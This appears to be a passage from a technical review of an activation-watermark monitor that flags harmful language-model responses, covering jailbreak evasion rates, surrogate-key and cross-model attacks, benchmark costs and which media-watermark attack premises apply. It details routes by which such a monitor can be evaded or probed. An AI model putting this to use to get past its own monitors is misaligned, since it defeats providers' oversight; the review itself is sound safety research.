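The cone formula for image watermarks can't replace this step because it assumes that unmarked items have no preferred direction relative to the key, and training has pushed harmless responses towards negative cosines. The detector also uses a single cone rather than a double one, because a strongly negative cosine is evidence that a response is harmless. The false-positive rate holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration data, and it may change if users start asking for a kind of harmless text that was rare in that data.

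Scoring a response this way is about as cheap as running a linear probe.

### Attacks that ignore the monitor

Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with three monitors that have no key. LlamaGuard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B are public guard models that read text. ActProbe is a probe on hidden states, trained on the same examples and layers as the watermark. The table gives evasion rates, at a false-positive rate of 1%, for four families of jailbreaks not adapted to any monitor. A lower rate is better for the provider.

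| Jailbreak family | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | ActProbe | Activation watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| DeepInception | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Multilingual | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| AutoDAN | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The watermark had the lowest miss rate on three of the four families, but it was only 5 to 10 percentage points below the next-best method. On the fourth, the ordinary probe's miss rate was 13 points lower than the watermark's. Averaged over all four, the watermark missed 54% of harmful responses and the probe missed 64%.

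These are high rates for every monitor. If one response in a thousand is harmful, then in a million responses the watermark would catch between 320 and 660 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 3% to 6% of its alarms would be correct. A provider would need a more precise system to sort the alarms, as in the cascades that Google and Anthropic use.

A monitor that often misses harmful responses can still catch a persistent user. If someone obtains ten harmful responses and the monitor has a 0.68 probability of missing each one, the chance that it misses all ten is about 2%. This assumes that the misses are independent, but one person's requests tend to resemble each other, so the chance of missing all ten is probably higher.

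The probe in this comparison may also be weaker than the best ones, such as Alfano and colleagues' probe for cyber misuse. Nobody has published a comparison of an activation watermark with a probe of that kind on the same data.

### Attacks rehearsed on a surrogate key

The main argument for the key is that it makes the monitor harder to evade for attackers who prepare. Aremu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive version of AutoDAN, one of the four jailbreak families, that takes account of a surrogate monitor's output. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these attacks evaded the three monitors without keys at rates between 0.79 and 0.93, and the activation watermark at a rate of 0.37 ± 0.11.

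The figure of 0.37 is nevertheless a poor guide to the worst case, because the same monitor missed 0.68 of the responses to AutoDAN when the attack didn't take the monitor into account. An attacker who knows about the monitor can always act as if they didn't, so knowing about it can't make their best attack worse. Either the two tests measured different sets of responses, or the adaptive search was less effective than the ordinary one. For a provider, 0.68 is therefore the more cautious estimate from the July results.

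The mismatch may arise because the non-adaptive table covers cases in which the *base* model gave a harmful response. If the fine-tuned model refused some of those prompts, its detector would be right not to flag them, but they would be counted as misses in the table. That would understate the watermark's non-adaptive performance, but it would not make the adaptive results more certain.

The comparison with ActProbe also doesn't isolate the effect of the key, although Aremu and colleagues designed it for that purpose. The two monitors use the same training data and layers, but only the watermark involves fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning makes the hidden states of harmful and harmless responses more distinct, which could explain part of the watermark's advantage. Aremu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can copy the probe, which is not true of a company's private probe.

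Aremu and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the method the same and changing only the key. Using four keys, they prepared attacks against one key's detector and tried them on the others. The attacks transferred in six of 16 cases, or 38%, with a confidence interval from 18% to 61%. At the lower end, a new key would stop about four in five of the attacks that evaded the old one, while at the upper end most of them would still work. Sixteen cases are too few to tell which is closer to the truth, so the test is only weak evidence of how much protection the key adds.

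Some attacks transfer between keys, and an earlier version of the paper attributes this to responses that produce a weak watermark signal whatever the key. That explanation fits how the model learns to write the mark. Two models trained with different keys learn from the same labelled examples, so they may produce a weak signal on the same kinds of harmful response, and a new direction would not correct that. Image watermarks showed a similar pattern when an attack developed on one surrogate key removed marks made with another.

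The threat model allows attackers unlimited computing power, but the earlier version of the paper reports about 14 hours on one graphics processor for preparing adaptive attacks. The results therefore describe one search program with modest computing resources. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that their case is empirical and that better adaptive attacks may reduce detection. They do not prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve.

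### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker may not know which base model a service uses. In an earlier version, Aremu and colleagues prepared attacks on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from a different company, and sent them unchanged to the watermarked Qwen2.5-7B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the success rates were 0.24% for DeepInception, 0.5% for AutoDAN, 4.6% for Jailbroken and 13.2% for Multilingual.

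These numbers look far better than the evasion rates above, probably because they measure something different. Elsewhere in that version, the detector caught only 21.1% of harmful DeepInception responses at the same false-positive rate. A success rate of 0.24% is consistent with that if it counts every attempt, including those the model refused. Most of the failures may then be prompts that didn't work on the new model at all, rather than responses the monitor caught. The July version uses the same abbreviation, ASR, for the share of *harmful* responses that evade detection, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

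Changing the model did not make the detector's scores less informative overall. Aremu and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. For the attacks from Mistral, AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95.

### What the watermark costs the model

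Unlike a probe, an activation watermark changes the model customers use. The earlier version compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after watermarking on six standard tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original model | Watermarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 42.8% | 44.2% |
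| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| MATH-Hard | Difficult mathematics | 22.4% | 19.8% |

Four of the scores changed by no more than two percentage points, and two of those rose slightly. The school mathematics score fell much more. The share of wrong answers rose from 15.8% to 22.9%, so the watermarked model made about 45% more mistakes. The test has more than 1,300 problems, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Aremu and colleagues suggest that small changes in the hidden states can cause an error in one step of a long calculation and make the final answer wrong.

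They think better monitoring justifies this, but that depends on the service. A company selling a tutoring program might not accept it. Using a probe instead leaves the model's answers unchanged.

In the 72 configurations, higher learning rates moved the model farther from the original and reduced its benchmark scores. A provider could therefore use the drift penalty to reject unsuitable settings early. The July version adds HumanEval, a programming test, and describes the overall loss across seven benchmarks as small.

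The method also worked on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model's instruction-following score fell only from 82.4% to 81.9%. AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 on the four jailbreak families, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for the smaller model. Detection was better on the larger model for DeepInception and AutoDAN but worse for the other two, so it did not improve consistently with size in these tests.

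Both models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the tests used short answers. In the earlier version, responses were usually capped at 128 to 256 tokens, roughly one to two hundred words. The results don't establish how the score behaves over a long document or a conversation in which a model works for hours. Aremu and colleagues also warn that public benchmarks can't reveal every effect on answers to millions of users.

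### Identifying which rule a response breaks

A single direction can only indicate that a response broke some rule. A provider can also draw a separate direction for each of $N$ rules, train the model to use the appropriate one, and choose the direction with the highest score:

$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\max_{j}\, T_j$$

where $T_j$ is the response's score along direction $j$. Random directions are suitable because they rarely resemble each other. For 20 directions with 3,584 entries each, there are 190 pairs, and even the most similar pair would usually have a cosine of only about 0.05.

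Aremu and colleagues tested this by inventing 20 people, each with a date of birth, a birthplace, a short biography and a password-like secret. They taught the model these facts and assigned each person a direction. When the model revealed a secret, the highest-scoring direction belonged to the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Telling 20 fictional people apart is probably easier than telling 20 policies apart, although the paper describes this test as attribution across 20 policies. Each person had a unique name and secret, whereas real policies overlap, so a request for help with stealing passwords might break rules about hacking, fraud and privacy at once. The training also differed from the safety monitor's. Because the model had to learn new facts, it was trained on ordinary next-token prediction, without the penalty for drifting from the original model. The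 directions applied equally to all tokens of a response instead of mainly to the later ones.

Aremu and colleagues also used each person's direction as a separate detector. These detectors caught about 80% of the responses they were meant to catch, but the July version gives two false-positive rates for this result: 0.1% in the introduction and 0.01%, or one in 10,000, in the results section. Over a million harmless requests, each detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. If 20 detectors run together and their errors rarely coincide, the total could be nearly 20 times as high. Testing the lower rate properly would take many harmless prompts, since 10,000 would produce only one false alarm on average.

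According to Aremu and colleagues, the missed responses mostly had weak scores along the correct direction. Those scores overlapped with the highest scores of harmless responses and with the scores from other people's detectors. The remaining errors therefore came largely from responses that the model had marked too weakly, and choosing better-separated directions would not fix them.

### Labels from other models

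Aremu and colleagues relied largely on other language models to decide which responses were harmful, which they needed to know to count misses. Qwen3Guard-Stream marked where the harmful part of each training response began, and a GPT model judged test responses. The GPT model was instructed to call a response harmful only if it would actually enable harm. Refusals, warnings and vague or purely educational answers counted as safe.

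The judge's mistakes can raise or lower the measured evasion rate. If the judge labels a useless answer harmful and the detector doesn't flag it, the test wrongly counts a miss. If the judge overlooks a harmful answer, the test excludes it. This second error would make the monitor look better than it is if the monitor overlooks the same kinds of answers as the judge, which is plausible because the watermark was also trained on labels made by models. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may inherit these models' blind spots.

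*Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking* (2026), which tested six other watermarking methods on four language models, suggests that the problem occurs in practice. The watermarks could raise the success rate of jailbreaks as scored by a judge model. But there was often no matching increase in harmful help when people rated the answers, or when the researchers used StrongREJECT, a measure of how far an answer serves the harmful goal. The largest effects came from watermarks that alter token probabilities as the model writes. The activation watermark doesn't do this directly, but it does involve fine-tuning the model, so human checks of a sample of its responses would make the evasion rates more credible.

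### Changes between the versions

The earlier version relied mainly on AUROC. The activation watermark scored 0.93 on Jailbroken, 0.91 on DeepInception, 0.95 on Multilingual and 0.89 on AutoDAN, beating both guard models on all four. But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those with far too many false alarms for practical use. On DeepInception, the detector's catch rate was only 21.1% at a 1% false positive rate, despite its AUROC of 0.91. The July version reports evasion rates at that false positive rate in its main tables, which is more useful to providers.

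The earlier result implies a miss rate of 78.9%, which is higher than any miss rate for the watermark in the July tables, where the rate for the same family is 67%. The two figures may not be directly comparable because the experiments changed between versions.

The July version also adds ActProbe. The earlier comparison had no probe, so it couldn't separate the benefit of reading hidden states from the benefit of adding a key. ActProbe outperformed the watermark on one family, so the watermark no longer ranked first on all of them.

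The definition of "adaptive" also changed. The earlier version used the term for several jailbreaks that responded to the model or merely altered a request, even if the attacker had not consulted a monitor. Under the July definition, many of those tests are non-adaptive. They show how well the detector handles difficult prompts, but provide little evidence about how it handles attackers who test their attacks against it.

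The conclusion about keys also became more cautious. The earlier version's discussion says that attacks prepared for one key "do not transfer" to others, although its own measurements showed some transfer. In July, Aremu and colleagues wrote that such attacks do not *reliably* transfer, which better fits the observed transfer in 6 of 16 cases.

### Replications and later work

No independent group appears to have replicated these experiments or published a reply. A later paper, *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026), cites the method and shares two of its authors, but does not test it again. It examines whether watermarks in a model's output can identify the account that produced a text or image.

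They tested twelve watermarks, giving each of up to 16 simulated accounts its own key. Someone with the detectors and the list of keys could attribute at least 96% of outputs to the right account. Someone with neither could train a classifier on outputs from known accounts. With 4,000 examples per account, this classifier identified the source of new texts 73% of the time for one watermark, compared with about 6% for guessing. For images with the Tree-Ring watermark, accuracy was 91%. When all accounts shared a key, or the outputs had no watermark, accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing.

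These experiments show that outsiders can learn to recognise the effects of different keys in marked output without recovering the keys. An activation watermark puts its signal in hidden states that outsiders don't see. The three researchers did not test whether fine-tuning with a particular key leaves a recognisable trace in the model's text.

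## Which premises of the media results hold for activations

The media results hold only under certain conditions. Averaging works for an attacker who has marked pictures, and a sensitivity attack works for one who can query the detector. An attacker facing a monitor that reads a language model's hidden states may meet some of these conditions but not others. Each condition can carry over to activation watermarks, fail to apply as stated, or remain untested.

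The conditions for activations come from the threat model that Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) set out in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (the March title of their paper) and later refined.

### What removal and forgery mean for a monitor

Someone who removes a watermark from a film gets a clean copy of the film. The equivalent for a monitor is a harmful response that doesn't trigger the detector. The attacker receives the harmful text either way, because the monitor raises an alarm without blocking the response. But if the detector doesn't fire, the provider doesn't learn of the misuse, so it can't investigate the account or fix the weakness.

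The March threat model sets a strict standard for the attacker. Out of $N$ prompts, at least one must produce a harmful response, and the detector must stay silent on all of them:

$$D_k(\pi_t, x_t) = 0 \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, N$$

A contestant in BOWS could fail thousands of times and then submit the one picture that worked, whereas here a single alarm counts as a defeat for the attacker. Real providers can't be that strict, because honest users also set off alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest user who sends 100 harmless prompts has about a 63% chance of setting off at least one, if the errors are independent. One alarm is therefore weak evidence against any user, and a real attacker may get away with several.

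Forgery also takes a different form with activation watermarks. The provider's own model produces every mark, so nobody can make one elsewhere and bring it in. The equivalent is a deliberate false alarm, where a user makes the detector fire on a response that breaks no rule.

### Seeing the marked vectors

Every method that estimates a carrier from a collection of marked items starts from the marked vectors. All three kinds of attacker in Cayre and colleagues' theory have these vectors. Cayre and colleagues explain that media attackers can get them because the function that extracts the vector from a picture has no secret part, so anyone can apply the same wavelet transform as the embedder. With an activation watermark, the extraction function is the fine-tuned model, whose weights and hidden states stay on the provider's machines. An attacker who knows the base model can compute unmarked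 hidden states for any text, but not the marked ones.

The text does leave the provider's machines, though, and the fine-tuning that teaches the model to write the mark also affects the text. Could the text reveal something about the key? A standard identity from information theory shows what someone would have to measure. Let $p_0$ be the base model's distribution of responses to a prompt, $p_k$ the distribution after fine-tuning with key $k$, and $\bar p$ the average of $p_k$ over all keys. Then

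$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_0)\big] = I(k;x) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The left side is the total change that fine-tuning makes to the text. On the right, $I(k;x)$ is the information that one response $x$ carries about the key, and the other term is the change common to all keys. Training penalises a quantity closely related to the left side, which indirectly limits $I(k;x)$. If the fine-tuned model's text had exactly the same distribution as the base model's, it would reveal nothing about the key.

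The text does change, as the fall in the school mathematics score shows, but nobody has published a measurement of how much each of the two terms contributes. If fine-tuning damages arithmetic in the same way under every key, an attacker might be able to tell from wrong answers that a model carries a watermark, but learn nothing about the watermark's direction.

The nearest measurement is of marks in the output itself. In the later paper by Aremu and colleagues, classifiers learned to tell these marks apart by key, but they needed many examples. With only 100 training texts per key, they identified the correct key out of 16 in 11.3% of cases. A classifier for a single target key detected all 100 texts marked with that key and wrongly attributed 48 of 1,500 other texts to it. Accuracy was higher for images, but the image keys differed in settings such as the mark's radius and shape as well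 as in the random seed, so that result doesn't show how well classifiers can distinguish keys that differ only in the seed.

Those watermarks change the output on purpose, whereas an activation watermark changes it as a side effect that training penalizes. The classifiers were also trained on labelled output from every key, while users of a monitored service see output from only one key. Aremu and colleagues expect, but did not test, that marks which preserve the distribution of outputs would be harder to identify. They caution that protecting a single output may not protect many outputs taken together.

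The premise that attackers see marked vectors therefore doesn't apply as stated. Whether the text can partly take the place of the vectors is untested.

### Editing the marked vector

A film pirate weakens, jams or misaligns the watermark between embedding and detection. In a monitored chatbot, that stage takes place on the provider's machines, where the attacker can't alter the activations. Paraphrasing the response afterwards can remove a watermark from the text, but it doesn't affect the activation detector, which has already read the hidden states behind the original wording.

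In Quiring and colleagues' common formula for attacks on classifiers and watermarks, the attacker adds a chosen change $t$ to the vector. A chatbot user can't choose $t$, even though the threat model assumes that the user can send any prompt and that the provider doesn't filter prompts first. A prompt affects thousands of numbers at once, and the user can't see the result.

The response must also stay harmful, just as attacked images in BOWS had to meet a quality limit. If a prompt changes the response so much that it no longer helps anyone do harm, the detector should not flag it.

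The chatbot user has more freedom than the pirate in one respect, because any response that serves the user's purpose will do, while the pirate has to keep the same film. In watermarking terms, the user influences the choice of host. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility argument depends on a similar freedom, since their attacker can replace a marked response with any other of equal quality. But their attacker edits finished responses, and an activation watermark's detector never reads the edited version.

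Media results that assume direct edits therefore don't apply as stated. The organisers of the BOWS contests chose the pictures, so the results can't show how much an attacker gains from influencing the host.

### Getting answers from the detector

A disc player that checks for copied films reveals the detector's decision by either playing the disc or refusing to. Cayre and colleagues cite such devices as the typical setting for sensitivity attacks. A monitor on a language model's activations can raise an alarm without telling the user, and Aremu and colleagues assume that it does. The attacker does learn whether the model refused a request, but a refusal doesn't reveal the detector's score.

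However, alarms are useful only if someone acts on them. When a provider warns a user or closes an account, it reveals something about whether the detector flagged what that account sent. The threat model assumes that attackers get no such feedback, and therefore that the chance of evasion doesn't rise with the number of prompts. That conclusion is unsupported if the provider acts visibly.

Unlike the designer of a disc player, a provider can choose whether to reveal the detector's verdict, but hiding it also has drawbacks for honest users. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden detection could become opaque surveillance if providers don't disclose it, and that users may want to contest the rules it enforces. They say that a wider system has to provide transparency, due process and oversight. A provider that tells users why it acted and hears their appeals partly meets that need, but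 it also reveals part of the verdict.

The results about queries don't apply as stated while the provider keeps the detector's decisions secret. Enforcement reveals some of those decisions, but it gives an attacker much less information than a public detector would.

### A mark that the model has to learn

An additive media embedder puts the same carrier into everything it receives, so if the mark is missing later, something has usually weakened it. But when an activation detector misses a harmful response, the model may never have written a mark that anyone could remove.

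Tests without jailbreaks show that this happens. On a separate test set from BeaverTails, which also supplied the training examples, Aremu and colleagues report evasion rates of 0.33 for the watermark, 0.27 for the ordinary probe and 0.20 for Qwen3Guard, all at a false-positive rate of 1%. A model with no monitor should have an evasion rate of 1, as it does for every jailbreak family, but here its rate is 0.64. If the BeaverTails figures count all prompts instead of only the harmful responses, the watermark missed about half of the harmful ones. Whichever way they were counted, nobody was trying to evade the detector, so the misses were not removals.

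The catch rate also depends heavily on the kind of content. The March detector caught only 21.1% of harmful DeepInception responses but 73.8% of harmful responses from the Multilingual family.

Quiring and colleagues distinguish a watermark's designed boundary from a classifier's learned one. An activation watermark has elements of both, because the provider chooses the secret direction and the test, while the model learns from labelled examples when to produce the signal.

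Aremu and colleagues also repeated the training on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, two models from other companies. On BeaverTails, their AUROC was within two points of the Qwen models', as one would expect if the training labels largely determined how well the detector works. The models could still miss different responses.

Media marks also vary with content. Cox and colleagues changed strong components more than weak ones, and some pictures are hard to mark well. But an embedder can check each picture before release and strengthen a weak mark. To do the same for a response, a provider would already have to know that the response is harmful, which is what the mark is supposed to reveal.

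The media results assume that the mark is present whatever the content, and this doesn't hold for activations. When a detector misses because the mark is absent, the remedy is better training data, and there is little reason to expect a new key to help.

### One key for many responses

Cayre and colleagues measure the security level in items marked with the same key, so a small leak becomes dangerous when the owner uses one key for a long time. In media watermarking, Song and colleagues use one fixed set of patterns for every image, while Gesny and Giboulot drew a new key for each image in their tests.

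A provider with an activation watermark can't draw a new key for each response. Training builds the key direction into the weights, so every conversation with that copy of the model uses the same key. To change it, the provider has to fine-tune the model again and calibrate a new threshold.

Changing the key helps more with activations than with media, however, because films in circulation keep their old mark, while the detector reads only newly computed hidden states. An estimate of the old direction is therefore useless once the new model is in service. In their later paper, Aremu and colleagues make a related point about marks in output. An observer who has learned which key belongs to which account can't use that knowledge after the keys change without the list linking old keys to new ones. They recommend attention to how long keys last, but did not test changing them.

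It is uncertain how long changing the key would take for models much larger than the one that was fine-tuned in four hours. A company with such a model would also have to check that the new version still answers well and that its detector still works. It might therefore keep one key for the life of a model version, which millions of people could use.

The premise that a key is reused for a long time also holds for activations. But a key can be used for years without harm if nothing about it leaks, and whether it leaks depends on what the text reveals and how visibly the provider acts.

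### Weaknesses that a new key does not fix

Some attacks on media watermarks work without the owner's key. Lukas and colleagues trained an autoencoder using a surrogate key, and it removed marks made with keys it had never seen. An equivalent attack on an activation monitor requires that some harmful responses score low whichever direction the provider draws.

Aremu and colleagues suspect that this is the case, because some of the attacks in their cross-key test also worked against other keys.

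The July figure of six transfers in 16 cases (38%) should be compared with the miss rate for attacks that involved no such preparation. The watermark missed 54% of harmful responses on average, even when the jailbreaks weren't designed to evade a monitor. Preparing an attack against one key may therefore have contributed nothing to evading another, because the second detector might have missed those responses anyway. The two experiments used different samples, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. This explanation would still be bad for the provider, since it would mean that ordinary harmful responses evade the detector without any preparation.

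The published figures don't show how often detectors with different keys miss the same harmful requests. If two such detectors each missed 54% of harmful requests and their misses were independent, about 29% of the requests would get past both. If they always missed the same requests, 54% would get past both. The closer the true figure is to 54%, the less changing the key would help.

The small sample is the main reason for doubt. All the keys in the test also shared a base model and a set of training examples, so a provider that changed the examples along with the key might see less overlap. On present evidence the premise carries over, but its extent is uncertain and its cause is only suspected.

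### Deliberate false alarms

A media forger starts from a marked item or the detector's outputs, whereas a chatbot user has no marked vector to copy and no way to insert one into the model.

But a user of a monitored model may not need the key. A forger can't use a media owner's embedder, whereas anyone can prompt the provider's model. Whether a user can get the model to write a strong mark in a harmless response depends on what the model has learned to associate with the mark. Aremu and colleagues report no test of this.

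The reported false-positive rates come from harmless prompts that nobody had designed to trigger the detector, so they don't limit how often an attacker could trigger it deliberately. Similarly, an image watermark detector can have a false-positive rate of one in a million on ordinary pictures and still accept every well-made forgery.

Aremu and colleagues explain that in training they leave out the tokens before the harmful part because a mark there would encourage the detector to fire on stylistic openings and other generic features of conversation. Their aim was to reduce accidental alarms, but their explanation implies that the model could tie the mark to something other than harm. In the test with 20 invented people, no person's direction regularly set off the detectors for the others. The prompts in that test tried to extract secrets, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone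 tried to cause false alarms.

Forgery may have milder consequences here than in media. A forged mark on a photograph can mislead people who have no other evidence of its origin, whereas a reviewer at the provider can read the flagged conversation and see that it is harmless. The user who caused the alarm also draws attention to their own account. But reviewers who already face many accidental alarms may have little time for each. The risk of forgery has not yet been tested.

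### Test case: released weights

Publishing the base model does not affect the comparison, because the attacker is already assumed to know that model, which may be an open one such as Qwen2.5. If the provider publishes the *watermarked* model, however, anyone can run it and read its hidden states, so the attacker sees marked vectors, as in media.

That is the only premise that changes. On the provider's service, users still act through prompts and still get no answers from the detector. Aremu and colleagues exclude this case because they assume attackers cannot access activations or gradients, which measure how small changes would affect a model's output. They leave for future work the case where attackers have partial access. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the weights of such a model reveal about its key.

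Media tests that give the attacker full access usually disclose the detector's secrets as well, so they don't fill the gap. In Song and colleagues' test, the attacker had the decoder's gradients and, through them, the secret patterns. SpreadMark's detection rate fell to zero at its normal strength but stayed at 98% when the mark was made stronger and more visible. A provider that releases a watermarked language model would still keep the secret directions private.

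Release also raises a simpler problem, because people who run a model on their own machines have no monitor to evade. Quiring and colleagues observe that a media attacker who already has the original picture has succeeded. An attacker who can run a capable open model is in much the same position. Aremu and colleagues nevertheless consider their method particularly relevant to services built on open models, because attackers can approximate those services closely. In such a service, the monitor mainly protects what the provider has added, such as extra training or private information. One example is the invented secrets in the 20-person test, which the base model didn't know.

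### Test case: visible account bans

Providers already take visible action against users on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several grounds for a ban, including repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account in an unsupported location and breaching the terms of service. Banned users can log in to appeal. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* advises users to avoid prompts that may lead to disallowed content and says they can appeal through a link in the email notification. These pages don't link any action to an activation watermark, but they show what a user might see after an alarm.

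Bans change one premise, that the attacker learns nothing about the detector's output. The information they provide is far less precise than in BOWS, where a contestant submitted one picture and received a verdict on it. A ban may follow many conversations, and it may have nothing to do with their content. If most alarms are false, a sensible provider will check them before it acts, so a ban reflects the reviewers' judgement as well as the detector's score. The absence of a ban is even harder to interpret, because the provider may have recorded an alarm and decided to wait.

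A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, and less when one outcome is much more likely. If a provider bans 2% of a group of accounts, each account's outcome carries about 0.14 bits on average, and part of that may reflect location or payment rules rather than the watermark. By comparison, Westfeld used about 100,000 clear answers from the detector to remove the mark from each picture in the first BOWS contest.

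The assumption of silence therefore fails, but that alone doesn't mean the media results about queries apply to activations. Nobody has measured how much bans reveal about an activation watermark. The other premises are unchanged, since a ban doesn't reveal hidden states or let anyone edit them.

### The premises side by side

| Premise of the media results | What the activation threat model grants | Verdict | Effect of the test cases |
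|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sees marked vectors | Users see only text; hidden states stay with the provider | Does not apply as stated; leakage through text is untested | Holds if the provider releases the watermarked weights |
| The attacker edits the marked vector | Users choose only the prompt, and the response must stay harmful | Does not apply as stated | No change |
| The detector answers queries | The detector gives users no answers | Does not apply as stated | Bans give delayed and noisy answers |
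| The embedder adds the mark whatever the content | The model has to learn which responses to mark | Does not apply as stated; a miss may be a failure of learning | No change |
| One key serves for a long time | One key for each fine-tuned model, with a new training run to change it | Carries over, but does harm only if something leaks | No change |
| Some weaknesses are common to all keys | Attackers may practise on surrogate keys | Carries over on limited evidence | No change |
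| A forger can make the detector fire | Users can prompt the model that writes the mark | Untested as a deliberate false alarm | No change |
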